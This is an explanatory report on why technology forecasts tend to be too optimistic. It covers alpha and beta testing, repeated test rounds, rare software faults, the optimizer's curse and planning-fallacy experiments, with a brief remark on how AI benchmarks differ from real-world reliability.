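# Why forecasts of technological progress tend to be too optimistic: problems found in testing, and whether AI is an exception

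## What is being claimed, and what alpha and beta tests are

Technology forecasting means predicting what a new machine, medicine or computer program will do, what it will cost, or when people will have it. Forecasters have a reputation for promising too much too soon. One of the more concrete explanations is that people who plan a new product allow time to build it, and perhaps to test it, but none to fix the problems the tests reveal. Engineers call the two main rounds of testing before release the alpha test and the beta test.

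In this report, a forecast is optimistic if it predicted an earlier date, a lower cost or a higher performance than what actually happened, and pessimistic if it erred the other way. These labels don't depend on whether anyone wanted the outcome. A physicist who expected an atomic bomb by 1943 would have made an optimistic forecast, even if the prospect appalled them.

The popular form of the complaint is Amara's law, which says that people tend to overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, an American researcher who was president of a forecasting organisation called the Institute for the Future. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, and notes that the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider was already calling a similar saying a "modern maxim" in 1965. Amara's remark is probably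 older than 1978. Matt Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* quotes Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984. Saffo expects that the first instance is in a report from the 1960s or 1970s, and adds that Amara thought of it as an observation rather than a law.

Cases that fit the law are easy to find. One of Ridley's is electricity: engineers had good light bulbs, dynamos and motors by 1885, but factories changed only in the early decades of the twentieth century. The law is hard to test, though, because it doesn't specify how long the short run is or how to measure an "effect". A believer can therefore count every disappointment as support for its first half and every surprise as support for its second. Ridley suggests that expectations are about right at 15 years, but that is a personal estimate.

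The first half of the claim does not always hold either. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* (2010), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko agrees that forecasts are generally too optimistic (commuting by helicopter, for example, never became common), but not that they always are. Mobile telephony did better than even some of its promoters expected, as computers, cars and railways had earlier.

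### Three claims in one

Anyone who blames over-optimistic forecasts on testing, and then wonders about AI, has three separate claims in play:

1. Forecasts of technology err towards optimism more often, or by more, than they err towards pessimism.
2. A main cause is the problems that tests bring to light, for which the forecasters left no time.
3. AI follows the same pattern (or, on the opposing view, breaks it).

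To check whether forecasts are generally too optimistic, someone has to collect forecasts that named a date or a quantity, without selecting them by how they turned out, and compare them with what happened. A list of famous blunders is not enough, because the forecasts on it were chosen for being wrong.

Late projects alone are not enough to support the claim about testing. The delays have to arise during testing, and even then their cause can be hard to establish. American weapons programmes frequently cite problems discovered in testing as the reason they cannot deliver faster, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. But GAO thinks testing is often just the "canary in the coal mine". In its view, the programmes started with unrealistic business cases, including overly optimistic assumptions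 about how they would perform in the tests, and the tests then exposed these flaws. If GAO is right, a delay that appears in testing may have been caused years earlier. The two explanations for the delays overlap, because assuming that the tests will go well is one way to leave no time for repairs. They differ on whether extra months for repairs would have saved a plan that was also wrong in other ways.

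AI needs a separate claim because its developers can measure its abilities long before anyone depends on it. They can score a new system on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, within days of finishing it, but they need much longer to find out how reliable it is in an office or on a road. A forecaster could therefore be too pessimistic about a system's benchmark scores and too optimistic about the same system's everyday use.

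### Four things people forecast

People arguing about whether forecasters are too optimistic can easily misunderstand each other if they have different kinds of forecast in mind. Forecasters commonly predict four things: when a technology will be invented, when a project will be finished, what cost or performance a technology will reach, and when it will be widely used.

Somebody who forecasts an invention has no list of the steps that remain, so the error can be very large in either direction. Some inventions also arrive without anyone having forecast them. *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, a column in Communications of the ACM, recounts that in 1892 the American Press Association asked 74 prominent people to describe the world a century later. They expected railways and pneumatic tubes to be the main means of transport, and none of them foresaw broadcasting or the computer.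 Scoring only the forecasts that were made counts predicted inventions that never arrived but leaves out unpredicted ones that did, so it makes people's expectations look more optimistic than they were.

A project's planners have at least listed the work, but their list includes only the tasks they know about, and a surprise can add months to a schedule far more easily than it can remove them. People also tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar ones ran late, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. If unplanned repairs after testing matter to any forecasts, they should matter to project schedules.

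Forecasts of cost or performance often rest on a trend instead of a plan. The best known trend is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, which Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 and which guided the chip industry for nearly 50 years. The data points in such a trend are products that reached the market, so the trend already includes any time their makers lost in testing. A forecaster can therefore extend it without considering testing and still be about right until the trend meets some limit. The promised price of one particular aircraft is much more like a finishing date, because it doesn't automatically include the effects of problems found in testing.

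The date of wide use depends on buyers, laws and habits as well as on the product. Digitopoly's *Amara’s Law*, a 2026 column by the economist Shane Greenstein, attributes the early disappointments to "friction" from purchasing departments, compatibility checks, training, and staff who like their old routines. MP3 compression of digital music, for example, worked, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted it, but there were no licences or workable means of payment, and a stable business took years to appear. Such a delay is poor evidence that anyone forgot about testing.

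The wait for wide use can also be very long. In the 1960s, researchers at MIT predicted that computing sold as a utility, roughly what people now call the cloud, would be common by the 1980s. The Communications of the ACM column puts their error at 30 years. But promoters of mobile telephony underestimated how widely it would be used. Forecasts can also underestimate how long old technologies will last. Odlyzko notes that both supporters and opponents of the railway expected it to replace horses, but people and goods still had to get to the station, and the number of horses in Britain did not peak until 1905.

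### From prototype to release

A product usually starts as a prototype, a version built to show that the idea can work. Once the product is nearly complete, it goes into an alpha test, a trial by its makers or under their control. A beta test follows, in which outside users try the product under real conditions before general release.

Definitions of alpha testing differ slightly. ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms*, from the American board that certifies software testers, defines it as testing at the developers' site by potential users or an independent team. The University of Ottawa's *testing performed by users and clients*, a page of course definitions, describes it as testing by users or clients under supervision. Under both definitions, the developers choose the setting and can watch the tests.

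In a beta test, according to the *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (2019) from ISTQB, the international counterpart of the American board, users work at their own location, with no set procedure, and usually record only the faults they notice. Because these users have varied equipment and real work to do, they can find defects that every earlier round of testing missed. ISTQB also warns testers not to rely on beta testing alone, because nobody can guarantee that users will try every function, and the defects they do find are found late. Raymond Chen wrote in *Windows Confidential*, a column on Microsoft's practice, that by the time Windows went out as a beta, its engineers could no longer make significant changes to its architecture. If a deep flaw turns up at that stage, the company has to either delay the release for a long time or ship the software with the flaw.

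Many companies ship unfinished products. In *Why We're All Beta Testers Now*, David Pogue describes advising business students to get software right the first time. Students who had worked at software firms told him that every product ships with known bugs. Companies also use the label "beta" more loosely than they used to, and Google kept it on Gmail for five years. A firm that sells an unfinished product can still meet its release date, but its customers then run into the problems that testing would have found, and a count of delays won't include those problems.

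The names "alpha test" and "beta test" come from IBM. In *SPACE/1401 Product Test*, Chuck Branscomb (2011) recalls three tests of the IBM 1401, a business computer of 1959. The A test came before the company announced a machine, the B test before it began production, and the C test before it shipped to customers. A separate department ran all three, and a division president who wanted to announce a machine without its approval had to go to a corporate committee. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives a different account under *beta*, in which the A-test was a study of whether a machine was feasible and could be manufactured, done before any commitment to design it, and the B-test showed that an engineering model worked as specified. Branscomb's account is more reliable for the 1401, which was already a fully working system when it entered its A test, although Branscomb was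 recalling events from half a century earlier and admits to guessing several dates.

The Greek letters seem to have come into use with software. IBM's testing departments began testing programs in mid-1961, according to Palmer and Mokotoff (2009), in *1401*, and Palmer mentions "alpha tests" of the System/360 computers in early 1964. Mokotoff remembers something closer to a modern beta test, although its users worked for IBM. In 1960 the two programmers who wrote Autocoder, a programming system, gave an early version to an IBM data centre in the Time/Life building, and the staff there occasionally told them about bugs.

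The 1401 also shipped on time. IBM had committed to shipping in September 1960, and the first system left the manufacturing floor at 11.30 p.m. on the 30th. IBM had made that commitment a year ahead, only after a complete machine had passed the A test and much of the uncertainty was gone. Its forecast of demand was far less accurate, and too pessimistic. IBM planned to build 800 machines in the first full year, but received so many orders that it built 1,700.

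### Weapons and medicines

Armed forces divide testing in a similar way. In the United States, contractors and government staff first carry out developmental tests, which check a weapon's design against its specification. Operational tests come later, and *Title 10* of the U.S. Code defines them as field tests under realistic combat conditions to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". By law, the Pentagon's director of operational testing may advise on developmental tests but has no other responsibility for them. According to GAO, operational tests have traditionally used weapons from the first small production run, so production has already begun when ordinary troops try them.

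The Code of Federal Regulations' *Phases of an investigation* divides American clinical trials of new medicines into three phases. Phase 1 generally gives the drug to 20 to 80 people to learn how the body handles it and what side effects come with rising doses. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take part in controlled studies of whether the drug works against a particular disease. Phase 3 expands the trials to several hundred or several thousand people to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks.

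Phase 3 drug trials can overturn promising results from phase 2. The US Food and Drug Administration's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* describes phase 3 trials that failed to confirm promising phase 2 findings on effectiveness in 14 cases, on safety in one, and on both in seven. The FDA chose these cases because the results diverged, so we can't infer a failure rate from them. Drug trials are also only loosely comparable to software tests, because a phase 3 trial is far more systematic than a beta test and a company can't fix an ineffective drug with an update.

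### One product, stage by stage

Suppose a small firm designs a leak detector for houses, a box that fits on the main water pipe, detects the sound of escaping water, and closes a valve to cut off the supply. GAO's *Best Practices* (2000), which compared weapons programmes with leading commercial firms, found that the firms brought their products through three levels of maturity: the components work individually, then together in a controlled setting, then together in a realistic one.

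In separate bench tests, the microphone detects a leak, the motor turns the valve and the radio connects to a phone. The firm announces that the detector will be on sale in a year. The engineers then assemble the first complete prototype. When it shuts off the water, it falsely reports a leak because the microphone picks up the sound of the motor, a problem that testing either part alone could not have revealed.

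A rubber mount solves it, and 20 units go into an alpha test in a plumbing laboratory and a few employees' homes. A separate team works through a list of taps, toilets and washing machines. After some weeks it is clear that a battery meant to last two years will last five months, because the radio keeps retrying from inside a metal cupboard. But everyone in this test knows how to fit the box, and most of the pipes are new.

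In the beta test, 300 units go into strangers' houses, and some people fit them upside down. Some water softeners flush themselves at three in the morning, and because this sounds like a burst pipe, it triggers the valve to shut off the water. The owners get up to dry taps, and many disable the valve after a second false alarm. A software update fixes the false alarms. In older houses, limescale jams the valve. Fixing that requires a stronger motor, which needs a bigger battery and therefore a bigger case, but the firm has already paid for the moulds for the current case.

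One company that GAO visited used the term "late cycle churn" for the scramble to fix a significant problem discovered late in development. GAO found this fairly common in weapons programmes, where tests of a full system often turned up faults that earlier tests could have caught. The jammed valve is such a fault, because the firm could have tried the motor on a scaled-up pipe in the first month. It is much harder to see how the firm could have learned early that tired owners would switch off the one function that mattered.

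Users can find benefits as well as problems. Greenstein describes how VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays, learned that dentists liked its coloured overlays because they could show them to reluctant patients. The company then changed the design to suit this use.

Even a good beta test can miss faults that appear after general release. A fault that affects one detector in 5,000 has about a 6% chance of appearing in a trial of 300, but if the firm sells 50,000 detectors, it should expect ten with the fault. A seal that fails in its second winter will pass any eight-week trial, however many households take part.

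## Why tests reveal problems that no schedule allowed for

Engineers can't list in advance the faults a test will find, because they would already have fixed any they knew about. But simple probability gives a rough estimate of the delay such faults will cause, and it shows how a schedule can be far too short even when its author was right about every task. Products often need several rounds of testing. They have many parts, some of their faults appear only after very long use, and firms tend to choose the plans with the most optimistic estimates. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

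### Repeated rounds

Suppose a round of testing, including any repairs, takes three months, and a product has a 40% chance of passing each round. The planner allows three months. The average number of rounds is 1 divided by the chance of passing, or 1/0.4 = 2.5, so testing takes 7.5 months on average.

The planner's choice is understandable, because one round is the most likely number for any value of p. Here the product has a 40% chance of needing exactly one round, a 24% chance of needing two and a 14% chance of needing three, and the chances keep shrinking from there. But no product can pass in less than one round, so with these odds a planner who always schedules the most likely outcome will be late 60% of the time and never early. About one product in eight will need at least five rounds, or 15 months.

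In practice the chance of passing should usually rise from round to round, because engineers learn from each failure. If it is 40% in the first round, 60% in the second and 80% from then on, the average falls to 1.9 rounds, or 5.7 months, which is still almost twice the plan. But a repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that most models of software reliability assume that repairs work. They add that the only way to be confident that a repair hasn't introduced a fault is to run the software for a long time without a failure. Ed Adams of IBM traced the failures that customers reported in nine of the company's most widely used programs. Most of these failures came from an attempt to fix an earlier one, according to Cobb and Mills (1990) in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*.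 Cobb and Mills were promoting a method that replaces much of this debugging with mathematical proof, so they had a reason to stress the point.

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 software, wrote that testing is usually the worst-scheduled part of programming. Brooks gave it half of the total time, with a quarter for testing components and early versions of the system and a quarter for testing the complete system. Few of the conventionally planned projects that Brooks examined had allowed that much, but most ended up needing it, and many were on time until they reached system testing. If a 12-month plan allows three months for testing, but testing turns out to take half of the total time, the project lasts 18 months even if the other nine months of work go perfectly. Brooks was drawing on personal experience, though, and the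 chapter has no table of projects for readers to check.

### Many parts

If a product has ten parts and each has a 90% chance of passing its first test, the chance that all ten pass is only 35% (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). With 20 parts, it is 12%. A manager could get an honest "almost certainly" from each of ten teams and still have a product that will probably fail. For a ten-part product to have a 90% chance of passing, each part needs about a 99% chance.

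Waiting for the slowest part makes this worse. If the teams work in parallel and each repeats its test until its part passes, each part needs an average of 1.1 rounds, but it takes an average of nearly 1.8 rounds for all ten to pass.

Parts that pass alone can also clash, as when the leak detector reported a leak because its microphone picked up the sound of its own motor. Ten parts make 45 pairs. If each pair has a 1% chance of clashing, there is a 64% chance of no clash, and the product's chance of passing first time falls from 35% to 22%. The number of pairs is n(n−1)/2 for n parts, so it grows much faster than the number of parts. Twenty parts make 190 pairs, and the chance of no clash is about 15%.

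These calculations assume that the parts pass or fail independently, which they often don't. If one careful team made all ten, or if they all rely on the same reliable component, they will tend to pass together, so the chance that all ten pass will be above 35%. If they always pass or fail together, the chance is 90%. Multiplying probabilities is therefore most misleading when someone has split a single risk into several steps and counted it each time.

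### Rare faults

Suppose a fault in a program causes failures at random, on average once in 10,000 hours of use. The chance that it causes no failure in t hours is e^(−t/10,000), where e is about 2.718. An alpha test of 1,000 hours therefore has about a 90% chance of missing the fault, while a beta test of 100,000 hours has only about one chance in 22,000 of missing it. Both tests can take five weeks, because ten employees who each use the program for 20 hours a week reach 1,000 hours in that time, and 1,000 outside users reach 100,000 at the same rate.

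Suppose the program has 100 such faults. The alpha test reveals about ten, and the engineers fix them. About 90 remain when the beta test begins. Outside users then run the program for a total of 20,000 hours a week, so about 78 of the remaining faults appear in the first week. A team that had set aside time for only ten more repairs would fall far behind schedule.

Outside users also find faults because they do different things. Derek Jones, who studies software engineering data, writes in *Good enough reliability models* that people notice a fault only when a programmer has made a mistake, a user enters something that triggers it, and the effect spreads far enough to be visible. Employees rarely enter what a confused outside user would. Brady, Anderson and Ball say in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* that, in their experience, a debugging team soon stops making much progress,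 but another tester who takes over the same software often finds important bugs quite quickly.

Something similar seems to have happened with the Tropico-R telephone exchange, one of the systems Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) used to check their theory in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. The early figures showed long periods between failures, probably because they came from validation tests that didn't match real use. Even after years of accumulated operation, the software sometimes became less reliable again, apparently when new exchanges opened at sites with different settings or calling patterns.

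The best-known evidence on rare faults comes from Adams's 1984 study of nine IBM programs. Cobb and Mills summarise the figures, grouping the faults by how long one user would take, on average, to encounter each one.

| Average wait for one user to meet the fault | Share of all faults | Share of the failures users met |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
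| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

Faults this rare could be found only because many customers ran the same software. If a fault occurs on average once in 5,000 years of use, then among 5,000 customers, someone will run into it about once a year.

The two most common groups contain 1.4% of the faults but caused more than half of the failures, while the two rarest contain over 60% of the faults and caused only 2.9% of the failures. Early in testing, the faults that cause the most failures appear quickly, and fixing each one makes an obvious difference. Near release, most of the remaining faults are so rare that a team could test for months, fix everything it found, and barely improve the program. A manager who expects the early rate of improvement to continue will promise too early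 a release date. But a firm that makes word processors can reasonably stop once the common faults are fixed, and leave the 5,000-year faults unfixed.

Adams's study is old and covers one company. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set "tiny" but says it is still one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had this information because it charged customers by machine usage.

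Littlewood and Strigini measured the slowdown in another program, a command and control system. By its 40th failure, the program had been tested for 6,380 units of time and was expected to run for another 289 before failing again. By the 130th failure, it had been tested for 74,364 units and was expected to run for another 1,054. Nearly 12 times as much testing had made it less than four times as reliable. Anyone who assumed at the 40th failure that reliability would keep growing in proportion to testing would have expected to reach 1,054 after about 23,300 units of testing, less than a third of what it took. This is one program, analysed with one model, but Littlewood and Strigini had consistently seen the same slowdown in their other work.

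Brady and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. The chance that any single bug survives t tests falls exponentially with t. But a large program has some bugs that cause failures far more often than others. As testers remove the common bugs, the rare ones cause most of the remaining failures, so the failure rate of the whole program falls much more slowly, as k/t, where k is a constant. Making a program twice as reliable therefore requires doubling the total amount of testing. A program that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing, and usually more.

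Bishop and Bloomfield showed that if a program starts with N faults and its makers fix each one when it appears, then after t hours the failure rate is at most N/(et). For 100 faults and 1,000 hours, that means one failure every 27 hours at worst. This worst case occurs when each fault takes exactly 1,000 hours to appear on average. More common faults would probably have appeared already, and rarer ones would cause fewer failures. The formula assumes that every repair works and that the pattern of use stays the same. It also implies that the slowdown Littlewood and Strigini observed can't get worse forever, because every program has a finite number of faults.

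The last stretch is longest for products that must almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement that critical aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years of running for one machine, or 114 years for 1,000 machines running at once. Makers of driverless cars face a milder version of this problem. Even a test with no failures gives only modest reassurance. In an email discussion with Jones, a colleague quoted Littlewood's rule of thumb that a program that has run for n hours without failing has about a 50% chance of failing in the next n hours.

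### Choosing the most promising plan

Choosing a design because it has the shortest estimate can also make a forecast too optimistic, even when the engineers' estimates are right on average. Suppose a firm has three possible designs for a battery, each of which would actually take 24 months to develop. The engineers' estimates are unbiased, with a standard deviation (a typical error) of six months. If the firm picks the design with the shortest estimate, that estimate will be about 19 months on average, so the firm should expect to finish five months late.

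Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and Ben-Haim (2020) sets out the proof in formulas in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose the estimate of each option equals its true value on average. The highest estimate can't be lower than the estimate of the truly best option, so on average it is at least as high as the best option's true value. The chosen option's true value can't be higher than the best option's. The winning estimate is therefore too high on average, unless the errors are too small ever to affect which option wins. For durations, where the shortest estimate wins, the winning estimate is too low on average.

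The disappointment grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the average at 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options and about two for 30. At that rate, the battery firm would be a year late if it chose from 30 designs. The effect is weaker if the options really differ, because the one that looks best is then often the best. In a 2007 correction to their 2006 paper, Smith and Winkler calculate an average disappointment of 0.54 when the three true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. The 2006 paper had considerably understated the effect, giving 0.22 and 0.05, because of an error in the simulation.

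A firm that ends up disappointed may still have chosen the best option. In the three-option case with true values one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. The firm's mistake is to take that estimate at face value. Smith and Winkler recommend moving every estimate towards the average for such projects, and moving it further when the estimates are noisier. If battery projects average 24 months, and the engineers' errors vary as much as the true durations do, the firm should move each estimate halfway to the average, so an estimate of 16 months becomes 20.

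A new technology often goes through several choices of this kind before anyone tests it. Engineers choose a design, managers choose a project, a customer chooses a bid, and each choice favours whoever has underestimated the work. The first thorough test may be the first new evidence that nobody selected because it looked good. Drug companies have a similar problem when they choose medicines for phase 3 trials based on their phase 2 results, since some of those results were lucky. The curse also partly supports GAO's view that tests often reveal that a plan was unrealistic from the start. But it affects only the quantity that people choose by. If the battery firm had picked the cheapest design instead of the fastest, the curse would make the cost estimate too low, and it would distort the schedule only if designs that look cheap also tend to look quick.

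### When one working route is enough

Some technologies, however, arrive sooner than experts expected. In *Technology Forecasting*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen thinks that forecasters who treat progress as a chain of necessary steps are usually too pessimistic, because a technology needs only one of the possible ways of achieving it to work. A critic could have shown correctly that the Wright brothers would never fly like birds, but been wrong to conclude that people would never fly. Vacuum tubes could not shrink indefinitely, but computers kept improving because engineers switched to transistors.

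If each of n independent routes to a technology has a chance q of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For five routes with a 20% chance each, that is 67%. A sceptic could therefore correctly predict that each route will probably fail and still be wrong to conclude that the technology will fail.

This argument works much better as a defence of forecasts about a whole field than of forecasts about one product. Suppose the five routes belong to five companies, and each promises a working product by 2030. The chance that at least one delivers is 67%, but each company still has an 80% chance of missing its own date, so on average four of the five promises will fail. A historian would find the companies' announcements far too optimistic, even though a forecast that someone would succeed by 2030 would probably have been correct.

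Forecasts for a field and for a single product also differ in timing, because a field succeeds when its fastest team does, whereas a product has to wait for its slowest part. If five rival firms each test a version of the earlier product, with a 40% chance of passing each three-month round, any one firm takes 7.5 months on average. But the chance that at least one firm passes in the first round is 92%, and the average wait for the first success is only about 3.3 months. Someone who wants the technology can switch to whichever firm succeeds, but a firm that has already paid for its moulds, signed contracts with suppliers and announced a design usually can't switch.

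The routes are often less independent than they look. Suppose all five depend on the same improved battery, which has a 50% chance of being developed, and each route has a 40% chance of working if it is. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 67% to 46%. Adding more routes can never raise it above 50%. Gwern accepts that a chain is the right model when every approach has the same bottleneck, or when a law of physics rules out the goal. It is also the right model for criticising one specific system, as anyone forecasting a single product must.

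Gwern's historical examples are weaker evidence than the arithmetic. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme both pursued several difficult methods in parallel, and at least one worked. Thomas Edison kept trying filaments until one made a useful light bulb. But these examples are famous because they succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often parallel efforts fail, and few developers have as much money as the American government spent on the bomb or the Moon landing. Gwern is also mostly concerned with whether a technology will arrive, and describes an error of 20 years as minor "in the grand scheme of things", but that is a very large error when the question is whether forecast dates are too early.

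### Why planners don't simply add time

Experienced engineers know that tests find problems and could make their schedules longer, but one difficulty is that the extra time needed can be embarrassingly large. In the example with a 40% chance of passing each round, a planner who wants to be 90% sure of finishing on time has to ask for five rounds, or 15 months, even though the most likely duration is three months. If the true chance of passing is 20%, the planner needs 11 rounds, or 33 months, and nobody knows before the first test which chance is right.

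Brooks thought that managers often know their schedules are too short but can't defend longer ones, because their estimates rest on hunches. *The Mythical Man-Month* uses the term "gutless estimating" for software managers setting false dates to match what the customer wants. Brooks wanted the profession to collect and share figures on productivity and bugs. Until those figures were available, he wanted managers to trust their own hunches, which he considered poor but better than estimates based on wishes.

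Familiarity with each part of a project may not help much either. People often overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave participants more experience of the separate events. Their estimates of the combined probability then correlated more closely with the true values, but were still too high by just as much. If engineers are like these participants, someone who has watched hundreds of motors and radios pass their tests will be good at judging which products are riskier, but will still expect too many of them to work the first time.

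Progress reports give little warning of delays. In the article version of *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks jokes that coding is "90% finished" for half of the coding time, and debugging is "99% complete" most of the time. When a delay becomes obvious in system testing, the delivery date is already close and the whole team is on the payroll.

Planners can also say that nobody could have predicted the problem, but an unforeseen problem is not always unforeseeable. A problem is unforeseen if nobody on the project thought of it, and unforeseeable if nothing they could reasonably have found out would have pointed to it. The limescale that jammed the leak detector's valve was foreseeable, since any plumber could have warned the firm. Many software faults are probably foreseeable too. Cobb and Mills describe the software of an IBM typewriter, which its programmers checked by logical argument and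 inspection. Millions of people used it for more than six years without a reported failure. Cobb and Mills picked their examples to promote such methods, so the typewriter is not evidence of what most teams would achieve, but it shows that a large program can reach its users almost free of faults.

Planners can allow for some of the delay caused by problems they can't foresee. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down next year, but can predict fairly well how many will. In the same way, a planner can count the rounds of repairs that similar earlier projects needed and allow for about as many. Adams's data suggest that unforeseen faults can follow very regular patterns when there are many of them. In each of the nine IBM programs, which included an operating system and a compiler, the share of faults that a user would meet only once in 5,000 years was between 31% and 35%.

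This works only if similar projects exist and somebody kept records of them. The makers of the first product of its kind have no such records, so they have to run a test to learn how likely they are to pass. They can still wait until after the test to name a date, as IBM did with the 1401, unless they need investors or customers before they can build anything to test.

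## Experiments on predicted finishing times, and the part played by incentives

Even planners who have records of similar projects often make little use of them. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky traced the planning fallacy to this neglect in *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report published as a paper in 1979. Most people plan from the details of the case at hand, such as the design and the staff. They picture the steps to completion and add up the time for each.

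A building, for example, will be finished on time only if no delivery is late, nobody goes on strike and the weather is normal. Kahneman and Tversky thought planners overestimate the chance that everything will go right. They also thought that planners who add extra time usually add too little, because they start from the original estimate and stay close to it.

Psychologists call this pull towards a starting number anchoring. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which experienced estate agents inspected a house and valued it. The researchers gave different agents different asking prices, up to 11% above or below the real one. The asking price affected their valuations, but the agents insisted that it hadn't. A project's first plan may affect later estimates in the same way.

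Kahneman and Tversky accepted that wishful thinking sometimes plays a part, but said the planning fallacy is common even when people are penalized for underestimating. They gave no figures for this.

### What students predicted

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the account in five studies of psychology students. In the first, they telephoned 37 students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in, as well as for a best-case and a worst-case date. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived, on average 55.5 days after the call.

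| Question | Average prediction | Share who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| If everything went as well as it possibly could | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| If everything went as poorly as it possibly could | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The average of 55.5 days leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so it understates the delay. Still, students who expected to take longer than their classmates usually did, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77.

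The second study tested whether the students made optimistic predictions only to look diligent. The researchers told some of the 104 participants that they would check the predictions against the results, and told the others only that the study was about student life. Both groups were equally optimistic. On average, participants expected to finish a piece of academic work in 5.8 days but took 10.7. They felt 74% sure of meeting their predictions but met only 37% of them.

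In the third study, students thought aloud while making a prediction. Plans for finishing the work made up 71% of their thoughts, possible future problems 3%, and past problems 1%. This is the closest these experiments come to showing that planners fail to allow time for problems. But the students who met their predictions hadn't thought significantly more about the past than those who missed them, perhaps because hardly anyone thought about it.

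The fourth study tried to get students to use their past experience when predicting. The researchers gave 123 students a computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks. One group just predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did this too, but also worked out what finishing date their past record implied for the tutorial and described how they might end up finishing then. In the fifth study, outsiders predicted when members of the first group would finish, after seeing those students' own predictions and either their thoughts, their past record or both.

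| Who predicted | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with no reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Students who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Students who also applied them to the tutorial | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |
| Outsiders judging the first group | 8.5 | 6.8 | 68% | 2.7 days |

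Recalling the past made little difference unless students also had to apply it to their predictions. Those predictions were right on average but no more accurate individually, because the students who finished earlier than they predicted balanced those who finished later. The outsiders were too pessimistic. Nearly half of them mentioned the student's past record when they explained their predictions, compared with 2% of the students.

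The tutorial took only about an hour, so unexpected difficulty can hardly explain why some students needed a week to finish it. They probably just started late. People can therefore be too optimistic about a date even when a task has no testing stage that could reveal unexpected problems, and some of the delay in real projects may have equally ordinary causes.

Later researchers have found the same tendency in many kinds of personal, academic and paid work, according to *Backward planning*, a journal article on whether people predict better if they plan back from the finish. A blog at Colby College describes a study suggesting that people underestimate the time a task will take by less if they divide it into parts, such as splitting "homework" into chemistry notes and a history article. The blog also reports that people who pictured the task from a third-person viewpoint considered more possible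 setbacks.

Kahneman and Tversky, however, worried that splitting a new product's cost into components encourages planners to ignore how similar products turned out. They suggested asking planners what percentage over budget the project will go, because that question reminds them of earlier overruns.

### Low estimates that win approval

The students could not win funding by predicting an early date, but people who promote large projects often can. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) makes the best-known argument that promoters deliberately deceive. It compared estimated and actual costs for 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun was 28%. Estimates had not improved in 70 years.

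Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that honest mistakes should make some forecasts too high and others too low, and that forecasters who were merely too hopeful would have learned from decades of overruns. They concluded that lying was the best explanation. They also cited interviews by Martin Wachs, in which American transport planners said they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. Wachs called most of this evidence circumstantial, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not claim final proof.

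Neither half of the statistical argument is strong enough to establish lying. Even honest estimates can turn out too low more often than too high if governments pick the projects that look cheapest, as the optimizer's curse implies. With three equally good options and unbiased estimates, the one that looks cheapest will cost more than its estimate 87.5% of the time. This doesn't show that selection caused the overruns, because nobody knows how many rival proposals these projects beat, but it does show that the overruns could have happened without deception.

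Honest error could also explain the lack of improvement. In Buehler's fourth study, students who finished late rated their reasons as more temporary and more specific to that assignment than students who finished on time did. If engineers explain their delays the same way, they could go through many late projects without expecting the next one to be late.

The interviews are better evidence because they concern what planners knew. A British planner told Flyvbjerg and a consultancy, "You know that the budget is too low", and added that it was hard to tell politicians this. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) quotes a consultant who recalled someone else explaining a run of low cost estimates by saying that with the true expected costs, "nothing would be built". These remarks suggest that some planners knowingly gave low figures, but they don't show how many do.

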